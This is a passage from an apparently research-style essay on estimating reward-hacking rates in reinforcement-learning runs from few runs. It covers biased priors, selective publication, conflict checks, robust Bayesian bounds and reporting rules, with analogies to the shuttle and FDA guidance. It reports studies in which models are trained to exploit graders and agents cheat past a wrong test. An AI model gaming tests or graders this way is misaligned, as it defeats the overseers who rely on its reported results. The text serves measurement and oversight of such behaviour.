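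EleutherAI, unusually, described its earlier attempts. Its first reinforcement learning experiments used Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The team tried single answers, second attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. When the models were not prompted to look for hacks, none of the runs within its budget reached a high hacking rate. The team measured hacking as the gap in reward between an exploitable grader and a secure one, and this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The gap still overstated hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

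The team then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt didn't ask for hacks, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, still exploited about 25% of the cases, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. EleutherAI continued with GPT-OSS because it mainly wanted models that hacked reliably. The later Qwen model, from August 2026, had first been trained on some 70,000 documents about reward hacking and another 2,973 about the exploits in this environment. Someone who saw only that model on exploit-rich problems would choose a prior for p close to 1, but a prior based on the first experiments would be much closer to 0.

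This bias can be large. Suppose that p varies across environments according to Beta(0.5, 2), which has a mean of 0.2, and that teams publish an environment only if the model hacks in all three trial runs. About one environment in 21 passes. Among those that pass, p follows Beta(3.5, 2), with a mean of 0.64. More runs in the published environments would not correct the bias, because 0.64 is the right average for them. The error comes from applying that figure to an environment that nobody selected for hacking.

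Pooling different kinds of exploit adds a further error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, distinguishes exploits of a learned reward model, exploits of visible tests, manipulation of the environment that runs the code, and neglect of qualities that nobody measures. The survey warns that these "should not be pooled into one rate". It also notes that searching for failures (red teaming) cannot show how common they are without a model of how the cases were sampled.

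Suppose that ten of ten runs exploit an overwritable test function and none of ten exploits a learned judge. Pooling them gives Beta(11, 11), with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.70, although neither environment's observed rate was near 0.5. For a new environment that is equally likely to be of either kind, the prior should put half its weight on Beta(11, 1) and half on Beta(1, 11). The chance that three new runs all have the same outcome is then 79%, compared with 28% under the pooled prior.

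A published environment can still serve as a reference for another environment whose designers also selected it for hacking. For an ordinary training environment, the analyst should look for the failed attempts, keep the mechanisms separate and discount the remaining evidence.

### Clean runs from developers who keep failures private

Companies may create the opposite bias. Suppose a developer trains in batches of three runs, with p equal to 0.3, and publishes a batch only if all three runs are clean. About a third of the batches qualify. After ten batches, the public record might show no exploits in nine runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.26 under the uniform prior, already below the true value. After a hundred batches, the record would show none in about 100 runs and the bound would fall to 0.03, so the error grows as evidence accumulates.

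Outsiders cannot tell how often developers publish only clean batches, because they cannot count unpublished failures. When a developer does this, every published batch is clean whatever the value of p. The likelihood is therefore the same for all values of p, and the runs should be given no weight. They become useful only if the developer also discloses how many runs it started, or commits beforehand to publishing all of them.

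The problem can also arise without dishonesty, when a developer patches the grader each time a run finds an exploit and then reports clean runs of the final recipe. Those runs are good evidence about that recipe but poor evidence about a new environment whose flaws nobody has patched. Ordinary software has long raised the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment of use, and that the methods of the time could not use a reliability figure from one environment to derive one for another. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures gives confidence that it has not.

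### A safety claim supplied by the prior

The errors so far distort an estimate. A strong prior can also supply a conclusion almost by itself. Suppose that a developer wants to claim, with 95% probability, that p is below 0.05, and has three clean runs. With a Beta(1, b) prior the posterior is Beta(1, b + 3), so

P(p < 0.05) = 1 − 0.95^(b+3).

This reaches 0.95 when b + 3 is at least 58.4, so b has to be about 56. Using Beta(1, 56) is equivalent to updating a uniform prior on 55 clean training runs that never took place.

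| Prior | P(p < 0.05) before any runs | After three clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 19% | 58 |
| Jeffreys | 14% | 44% | 38 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 62% | 68% | 40 |
| Beta(1, 56) | 94.3% | 95.2% | 3 |

Under Beta(1, 56), the three runs raise the probability that p is below 0.05 by less than one percentage point. The prior contributes the equivalent of 57 of the 60 runs in the posterior. Observed exploits would also have lowered the probability surprisingly little. It would still be 80% if one of the three runs had exploited, and 34% if all three had.

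With the uniform prior, 58 clean runs would take about 2,800 processor-hours at the rate that Deng and colleagues report for a small model, so there is a strong temptation to assume the result. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same pressure in safety-critical software, where the civil aviation target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In their example of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They argue that better models cannot remove these diminishing returns, because the failure data contain too little information.

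A reader can detect the problem if the developer states the claim's probability both before and after the runs. If the probability before the runs is 94.3%, the argument should be about the evidence for that figure rather than the three runs.

### Alarm that clean runs cannot end

The same device can also inflate an estimate. Suppose that a critic takes nineteen exploits from environments built to show hacking, adds one clean run, and uses Beta(19, 1) as the prior for an ordinary recipe. After 20 clean runs, the posterior mean is still 0.475, compared with 0.045 under a uniform prior. The critic would need 360 clean runs to bring the estimate down to 0.05. But under Beta(19, 1), the probability of 20 clean runs in a row was about one in 69 billion, so the sensible conclusion after those 20 runs is that the prior was wrong for this recipe. A critic who keeps updating it is ignoring the conflict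 between the prior and the data.

Cautious estimates at each step of a calculation can also make the result too pessimistic. If ten components each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10%. If each is given a cautious 5% instead, the answer becomes about 40%. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that something like this happened in the Apollo programme. Analysts used conservative failure rates for the subsystems and calculated chances of mission success so low that NASA abandoned quantitative risk analysis, which it would later need.

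### The space shuttle's boosters

By the time of the shuttle, estimates of failure risk had gone from too high to too low. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA experts, without formal analysis, put the probability of a solid rocket booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight. NASA told its risk analysts to use such opinions as data. A booster failure destroyed Challenger in January 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight.

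A much better prior was available. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that a range safety officer had studied all previous solid rocket flights and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. That count included early flights of designs that engineers later fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubles the risk per flight.

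NASA objected that the other rockets were unmanned and argued that, because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". The difference was relevant, but Feynman had already accounted for it in his allowance for special care. That allowance lowers the risk by a factor of about two from the figure for mature rockets, whereas NASA's figure was lower by a factor of at least 2,000.

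If each booster has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 25 flights is 64%. Under NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight, it is 1 in 4,000. If NASA's figure had been expressed as a Beta(1, 99,999) prior, one failure in 25 flights would have raised the posterior mean to only about 1 in 50,000, so the official risk would still have been negligible after the loss of a shuttle.

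The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not justify such confidence either. Under a uniform prior, the upper bound on the chance of a booster failure was still 11% after those flights. Westgard QC's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* quotes newspaper coverage of a much later reassessment, which put the risk for the whole vehicle at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. At those rates, the probability of 24 successes in a row was about 7%.

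The flights had also produced warning signs that were not counted as failures. Hot gas had eroded the booster seals on several missions, and officials took their safe return as evidence that erosion was acceptable. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis showing that a Bayesian estimate based on these near misses could have revealed a much higher risk before the accident. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a run that stays below the criterion for hacking while its share of exploiting answers rises.

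Feynman also found that the definition of failure had shifted. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. For the shuttle's main engines, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that standard no engine had failed. A laboratory redefines failure in the same way when it raises its cut-off for hacking after a run has crossed it.

Statisticians later combined failure data from five military solid rocket programmes with data from shuttle flights before and after Challenger to estimate the risk for the Galileo mission, which launched by shuttle in October 1989. They put the chance of a catastrophic booster failure at 1 in 60, with a 90% credible interval from 1 in 578 to 1 in 21. Different ways of combining the records gave similar central estimates but substantially different intervals.

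### The case for informative priors

The shuttle case shows that a bad informative prior can mislead, but it also supports using a good one. A uniform prior would have given a 50% chance of a booster failure on the first flight, which no engineer believed. The records of other rockets gave a useful estimate before the shuttle had flown.

Default priors can be just as absurd for exploits. If each of the 26 exploit types in EleutherAI's environment has its own independent uniform prior, the chance that the model learns none of them in the first run is one in 2²⁶, or about one in 67 million. The Jeffreys prior gives the same figure. Either prior would have made the slow learning that EleutherAI observed almost impossible. With a single uniform prior on the probability of learning any exploit at all, the chance that the model learns none in the first run is one half. What a default prior implies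 therefore depends heavily on how finely the exploits are divided, and choosing the division is itself a judgement about the case.

Winkler and colleagues reject the search for a default prior, but the FDA accepts default priors where no relevant information exists. It cautions, however, that they can give weight to values known to be unlikely, and that this matters when the data provide little information about a parameter. Three runs provide little information about a per-run exploit probability, so the caution applies to estimates based on them.

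An informative prior can also raise the standard of evidence. The FDA describes sceptical priors, which treat very large effects as improbable, and suggests them where several closely related drugs have already failed. A team that has watched countermeasures succeed in three runs and fail in ten has similar reason to doubt the next countermeasure. The errors described above are reasons to examine where a prior came from, but they do not make the uniform prior a neutral alternative.

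### What the FDA expects of borrowed evidence

Drug regulators have had to decide when borrowing from earlier data is acceptable. The FDA cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that it approved in 2022, whose final trial formally included data from an earlier trial in its main analysis. The agency's general guidance, issued in January 2026, was still a draft when the trade newsletter Clinical Leader covered it that June in *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), and its recommendations have no legal force. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the statistician Yuan Ji stresses that the agency does more than permit Bayesian methods, and interprets the draft as requiring companies to justify their priors and success criteria and to show beforehand how the design would perform.

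A company that wants its trial to borrow outside data should first explain why a trial without borrowing isn't feasible. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding question is whether the team could train more runs. A laboratory that can train twenty runs of a small model has a weaker case for borrowing than one that can train only two runs of a large model.

The company should then review all the relevant evidence, including any that suggests the drug works less well than hoped. It should describe each source it used and each one it left out, with the reason. The FDA typically wants records of individual patients instead of summary figures. Logs of individual runs would similarly let an analyst apply the new study's criterion for hacking to the old runs. The agency warns, however, that reanalysing completed studies can take advantage of results that were favourable by chance.

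In its guidance, the FDA often favours some discounting, and its example closely resembles the Beta(1, 56) prior. Suppose a company tests a drug in children and uses the adult results as the prior at full weight. The adult data alone would already meet the usual standard for success, and would often overwhelm the results in children, whatever they were. The FDA prefers a prior centred on a similar benefit but with more uncertainty. It also wants the company to report how many patients' data the prior is equivalent to, across the whole plausible range of results.

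Finally, the company should simulate the trial before it starts, including cases where the prior is badly wrong. For the three-run safety claim, simple arithmetic is enough. With a Beta(1, 56) prior, the developer makes the claim whenever all three runs are clean. A recipe with p = 0.1, twice the claimed limit, would pass 73% of the time, and one with p = 0.3 would pass 34% of the time. With the uniform prior and 58 runs, the recipe with p = 0.1 would pass only 0.2% of the time.

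The FDA advises against using this kind of false-positive rate to measure how much a prior borrows. The rate is calculated as if the drug had no effect, which contradicts a prior built on evidence that it works. For a safety claim, though, the values of p that are improbable under the prior are the harmful ones, so the developer should also report the pass rates at those values.

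## Testing and reporting dependence on the prior

When a team reports that p is probably below some limit, the support may come from the runs, the prior or both. Several procedures can separate the two, but each misses some cases. In a hypothetical example, one of eight runs finds the exploit, and the team wants to claim that p is below 0.3.

For whole numbers A and B, the probability that a Beta(A, B) quantity is below c equals the probability of at least A successes in A + B − 1 independent trials, each with success probability c. The uniform prior gives a Beta(2, 8) posterior, so the probability that the per-run exploit probability is below 0.3 is 1 − 0.7⁹ − 9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸, or about 0.80.

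| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | Probability that p is below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 | 80% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(1.5, 7.5) | 0.17 | 86% |
| Beta(1, 19) | Beta(2, 26) | 0.07 | over 99.9% |
| Beta(3, 1) | Beta(4, 8) | 0.33 | 43% |

Beta(3, 1) is the uniform prior plus two runs with the exploit, so someone who had seen the exploit in two runs of a similar environment might use it. The probability of the claim differs by six percentage points between the two default priors. One informative prior makes the claim almost certain, while the other makes it more likely false than true.

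### Comparing the count with the prior's predictions

A prior predictive check asks whether the prior had made the observed result improbable. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) traces the approach to the statistician George Box, who wrote about it in 1980. The version now in common use comes from Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*. For run counts it has three steps:

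1. Use the beta-binomial formula to find the probability that the prior gave to each possible count, from 0 to n.
2. Look up the probability of the observed count.
3. Add up the probabilities of all counts that were no more probable than the observed one.

A small total, conventionally below 5%, indicates prior-data conflict. Under Beta(3, 1), the probability of k exploits in eight runs is (k + 1)(k + 2)/330. One exploit has probability 6/330, and only zero exploits is less probable, at 2/330. The total is therefore 8/330, or 2.4%, which indicates that this prior conflicts with the data. The totals for the other priors are 30% for Beta(1, 19), 61% for Jeffreys and 100% for the uniform prior.

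*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) explains that details that leave the likelihood unchanged cannot show whether the prior and the likelihood disagree. The order of the runs is such a detail, so the check uses only the count. If the only exploit came after someone changed the training code, the count would not show that, and the analyst would need a separate check of the binomial model. Evans and Moshonov distinguish a bad model from a bad prior. A bad model has to be replaced, even when there is enough data to overcome a bad prior.

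No count can conflict with the uniform prior, because it gives all counts the same probability and the total is therefore always 100%. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) derives this result for outcomes with any number of categories. With eight runs, the Jeffreys prior cannot fail the check either, since its lowest possible total is 7.5%, which occurs at four exploits.

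A more serious limitation is that Beta(1, 19) passes the test, although it raises the claim's probability from 80% to near certainty. Passing means that the prior and the runs are compatible, but a compatible prior can still supply most of the conclusion. The test would flag Beta(1, 19) only if at least three of the eight runs had exploits. The Beta(1, 56) prior, which supplied a safety claim almost by itself, gets a total of 100% after three clean runs, and would still have passed, with 5.1%, if one of the three had an exploit.

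### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Power-scaling can detect this kind of dominance. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior density to a power α close to 1 and measure how far the posterior moves. Then they do the same to the likelihood alone. A beta prior stays a beta prior:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1).

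Scaling the likelihood makes each run count as α of a run, as in the power prior.

Their diagnostic is a distance between the cumulative curves of the original and altered posteriors. They treat a value of at least 0.05 per doubling of α as a sign of sensitivity, which for a normal posterior means a shift in the mean of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. With beta priors, the shift in the mean is easy to work out by hand. If the posterior is Beta(A, B), scaling the prior moves its mean at a rate of

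ln 2 × ((a − 1)B − (b − 1)A)/(A + B)²

per doubling of α. For the likelihood, k and n − k replace a − 1 and b − 1. Dividing by the posterior standard deviation gives these rates for 1 of 8:

| Prior | Shift from scaling the prior | Shift from scaling the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | −0.34 |
| Jeffreys | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Beta(1, 19) | −0.67 | +0.22 |
| Beta(3, 1) | +0.59 | −0.74 |

Under Beta(3, 1), both shifts are large and have opposite signs, which is typical of prior-data conflict. Under Beta(1, 19), the prior has three times the effect of the runs. Kallioinen and colleagues interpret high prior sensitivity with low likelihood sensitivity as a sign that the data carry little information relative to the prior. In one of their examples, which resembles a set of clean runs, a researcher believes that an event happens about once in a thousand cases, observes 100 cases without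 one, and gets an estimate that depends mostly on the prior.

The uniform prior always scores zero under power-scaling, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant. An analyst who ran only this test might conclude that the prior had no influence, although replacing it with the Jeffreys prior raises the claim's probability from 80% to 86%. Power-scaling also can't shift a prior's centre without changing its width, so it gives little information about the effect of priors centred elsewhere.

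The method is more useful for models with several parameters, where a prior can be strong by accident. Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from thirteen measurements and gave every coefficient the same, apparently mild prior. The method flagged only the coefficient for wrist circumference. Wrists vary far less than waists (the variances were 0.83 and 102.65), so the wrist coefficient had to be larger in magnitude, and the common prior was pulling it toward zero. With priors scaled to each measurement, the estimate went from −1.45 to −1.86 and the warning disappeared.

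A regression of exploitation on exposure could have the same problem. In a simulation with 25 yes-or-no outcomes per data set, estimates were highly sensitive to the prior when the data were completely or nearly separated, as they were in the core runs of Lyu and colleagues. An analyst who models variation between environments should scale only the priors for the overall mean and spread. Scaling the likelihood in such a model imitates having more runs per environment rather than more environments.

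Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior repeatedly until no warning appears. Changing the wrist prior was reasonable because it was a careless default. But a prior deliberately chosen from earlier runs is part of the argument, so a warning about it belongs in the report.

### Finding the prior that reverses the claim

An analyst can calculate which prior would overturn the conclusion instead of defending a single prior. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) credits the statistician I. J. Good with the argument for using Bayes' theorem backwards in this way. Good's example was extrasensory perception, where believers and sceptics would never agree on a prior. Each side can work out what prior it would need to keep its position after an experiment, and then has to justify that prior.

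Suppose the team will make its claim if p is more likely than not to be below 0.3. The claim fails once the posterior median rises above 0.3. With Kerman's approximation for the median, a prior that counts for s runs reverses the claim if its mean exceeds

c + (c(n − 2/3) + 1/3 − k)/s,

where c is the limit in the claim. For 1 of 8 and a limit of 0.3, this is 0.3 + 1.53/s.

| Prior sample size | Prior mean at which the claim falls to 50% | Conflict-check total for that prior |
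|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 36% |

No beta prior with the weight of two runs or fewer can reverse the claim. A prior with the weight of three runs can reverse it only if its mean exploit probability is at least 0.8.

The last column applies the prior predictive check to each reversing prior. The idea comes from Robert Matthews's Analysis of Credibility, which *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005* (2018) develops further. Matthews starts from a statistically significant effect and finds the sceptical prior, centred on no effect, that is just strong enough to make it non-significant. If the data conflict with that prior, the finding is intrinsically credible, because a sceptic would have to hold a view that the data contradict in order to dismiss it.

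By that standard, the eight runs rule out a sceptical prior with the weight of three runs, but not one with the weight of ten or twenty. A prior with a mean of 0.38 and the weight of twenty runs is compatible with one exploit in eight runs and still overturns the claim. The argument then has to be about what evidence justifies giving the prior that much weight.

The result also depends on the standard of proof. If the team requires a probability of 75% instead of 50%, adding about a third of an exploiting run to the uniform prior is enough to make the claim fail. A reversal analysis also covers only the family of priors the analyst chose. It doesn't test priors with two peaks, for instance, or the effect of a miscounted run.

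### Bounds over a set of weak priors

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model does away with the single prior. With two outcomes it is an imprecise beta model: the analyst fixes the prior sample size s and lets the prior mean take every value between 0 and 1. Updating each prior in the set gives a range of posterior means,

from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2 and one exploit in eight runs, the posterior mean lies between 0.1 and 0.3. It also falls in this range under every beta prior that counts for less than two runs, including the Jeffreys and neutral priors.

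The width of the range is s/(n + s), so it shrinks as runs accumulate. The table assumes that exploits continue to occur in one run in eight.

| Result | Range of posterior means | Range for the probability that p is below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 54% to 96% |
| 2 of 16 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 80% to 98% |
| 4 of 32 | 0.12 to 0.18 | 96% to 99.6% |

How wide a range is acceptable depends on the decision. If wrongly accepting the recipe is r times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the team should accept when the claim's probability exceeds r/(r + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and all the priors in the set lead to the same decision after eight runs. If a wrong acceptance is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and the priors lead to different decisions after eight runs but the same one after sixteen. If it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold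 is 95%, and it takes 32 runs for all the priors to lead to the same decision.

Another decision may not need more runs. If checking the next model by hand is worthwhile whenever the chance of an exploit exceeds 5%, the team should check it, because even the lowest posterior mean is 10%.

*Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley suggested a value of s between 1 and 2. Using s = 1 narrows the range for the claim to between 74% and 94%. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with components that fail together, found that s = 2 learns too fast when a count is zero. After eight clean runs, s = 2 would put the mean between 0 and 0.2, and someone with reason to think the exploit is common could fairly object that eight runs are too few to narrow the range that much.

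An analyst who knows something about the case can restrict the set of priors, for example to those with means between 0.05 and 0.2. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, point out that if every prior in the set has the same fixed weight, the width of the range of posterior means doesn't depend on the results. If each prior counts for ten runs, the posterior means after eight observed runs span 0.08 regardless of the number of exploits. One exploit gives 0.08 to 0.17 and six give 0.36 to 0.44, even though six is far more than the priors predicted. Letting the weight vary as well solves this. With weights from 2 to 20 runs, one exploit gives 0.07 to 0.18 and six give 0.25 to 0.64, so the range is much wider when the data conflict with the priors.

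### The worst prior consistent with a few beliefs

Engineers who certify software for reactors and vehicles use a stricter approach called conservative Bayesian inference, an early version of which Bishop and colleagues published in 2011. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can support, then searches all priors consistent with those beliefs, whatever their shape, for the one least favourable to the claim. The assessor checks only whether the answer under that prior is acceptable, whereas robust Bayesian analysis examines the gap between the best and worst answers.

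Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to tests that include failures. The assessor states a probability that the failure rate is at or below some target, and a lower bound on that rate. They prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on two values.

Suppose the team is 80% sure that p is at most 0.1 and certain that it is at least 0.01. The likelihood of one exploit in eight runs is proportional to p(1 − p)⁷. To hurt the claim that p is below 0.3, the worst prior puts the 80% where the likelihood is lowest within its range, at 0.01, and the remaining 20% where it is highest among values that break the claim, just above 0.3. The likelihoods are 0.0093 and 0.0247, so the worst-case probability of the claim is

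0.8 × 0.0093/(0.8 × 0.0093 + 0.2 × 0.0247) = 0.60.

Had all eight runs been clean, the same beliefs would have guaranteed 97%. After one exploit, the guarantee depends heavily on the floor:

| Lowest value of p considered possible | Worst-case probability that p is below 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 60% |
| 0.001 | 14% |
| 0 | 0% |

Admitting very small values of p can weaken a claim that p is small, because an exploit would be nearly impossible if p were 0.001, so seeing one shifts almost all the probability to the other value. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a similar collapse when they bounded the chance that software would handle its next demands. They don't consider a bound of zero too cautious, since it shows what the stated beliefs fail to rule out, and they suggest stating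 more beliefs. If the team can defend a 10% probability that p is below 0.01, 70% that it is between 0.01 and 0.1, and 20% that it is higher, the guarantee is 57% without any floor.

This caution can require many more tests. Under a uniform prior, it takes 4,602 tests without a failure to show with 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 demands. When Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate, the requirement rose to 46,861 tests. With one failure, the two requirements were 9,229 and 52,320 tests.

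But conservative inference can also require less testing than a standard analysis if the assessor states strong prior beliefs. Zhao and colleagues considered the claim that self-driving cars have no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. A classical analysis needs 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs only 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

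The worst-case prior depends on the claim. If the team reused the two values 0.01 and 0.3 for the stronger claim that p is below 0.2, it would again get 60%. The worst-case prior for that claim has an upper value of 0.2 instead, which gives 47%. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a prior in this way always gives an overly optimistic result.

The method protects against a wrong model of the runs only if the assessor also widens the model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) widens it to include tests whose outcomes may depend on one another, and its worst-case priors depend on whether failures were consecutive. According to Salako and Muhammad, work of this kind has found that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. For runs from a shared checkpoint, such departures could matter more than the prior.

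### Recording the prior and its predictions

All these tests are much less useful if the analyst chose the prior after seeing the runs. A team that already knew the result was 1 of 8 could pick any probability between 43% and 99.9% for its claim, then describe a reasonable-looking prior that produces it. A prior fitted to the result would also pass the conflict check easily.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026), a study of AI agents that share their work, shows how to record predictions in advance. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that only a forbidden cheat could pass it. Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol to the project's repository. The protocol fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a beta-binomial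 prediction interval for each hypothesis. Vaid dated and gave a reason for any later amendments, and states that the pooled analysis was planned only after the experiments.

The agents used released models with fixed weights, but the procedure suits training runs even better, because they are expensive and few. Before the eight runs, the team could have written down a 95% prediction interval for each prior. The interval is 0 to 2 exploits for Beta(1, 19) and 2 to 8 for Beta(3, 1). For the uniform and Jeffreys priors, it has to include all nine possible counts to reach 95%, so no result could have fallen outside it.

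Only the interval from Beta(3, 1) excludes the observed result of one exploit. The probability of exactly one exploit was 22% under Beta(1, 19), 11% under the uniform prior, 10% under Jeffreys and 2% under Beta(3, 1). A single result is weak evidence about which prior to prefer. A laboratory that recorded these probabilities for every new environment could multiply each prior's probabilities across environments and learn which priors tend to predict well.

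The same record should include the counting rule. In Vaid's first experiment, people who did not know the condition checked the submissions that the automatic detector flagged and found that only 78% were cheating. After the detector was revised, the figure was at least 99% in the next six experiments. Revising a detector is sensible, but readers need to know whether the revision came before or after the count, because with eight runs, relabelling one moves the posterior mean under a uniform prior by 0.1.

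### What to report

The FDA asks drug companies to plan analyses under alternative priors in advance and to include the results in the study report that they submit to the agency. It also wants an assessment of prior-data conflict, the code, and an explanation of any departure from the plan. An estimate of p from a handful of runs needs less paperwork, because a reader who has the counts can apply any beta prior with a few additions. A report should state:

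- k and n, with n covering every run that started. Collapsed or discarded runs need their own count.
- The criterion for counting a run as exploiting, the length of the runs, and whether the team fixed both before launch.
- The main prior, its sample size and the date on which the team recorded it.
- The source of any borrowed runs, how much each one counts for, and which candidate environments the team left out and why.
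- The claim's probability under at least two default priors and one sceptical prior. For 1 of 8 and a limit of 0.3, these are 80% (uniform), 86% (Jeffreys) and 43% (Beta(3, 1)). A claim that p is high would need a sceptical prior that favours low values, such as Beta(1, 19).
- The probability that the team requires before it will act on the claim, and the prior that would push the claim below it. At a threshold of 50%, a prior worth ten runs would need a mean above 0.45.
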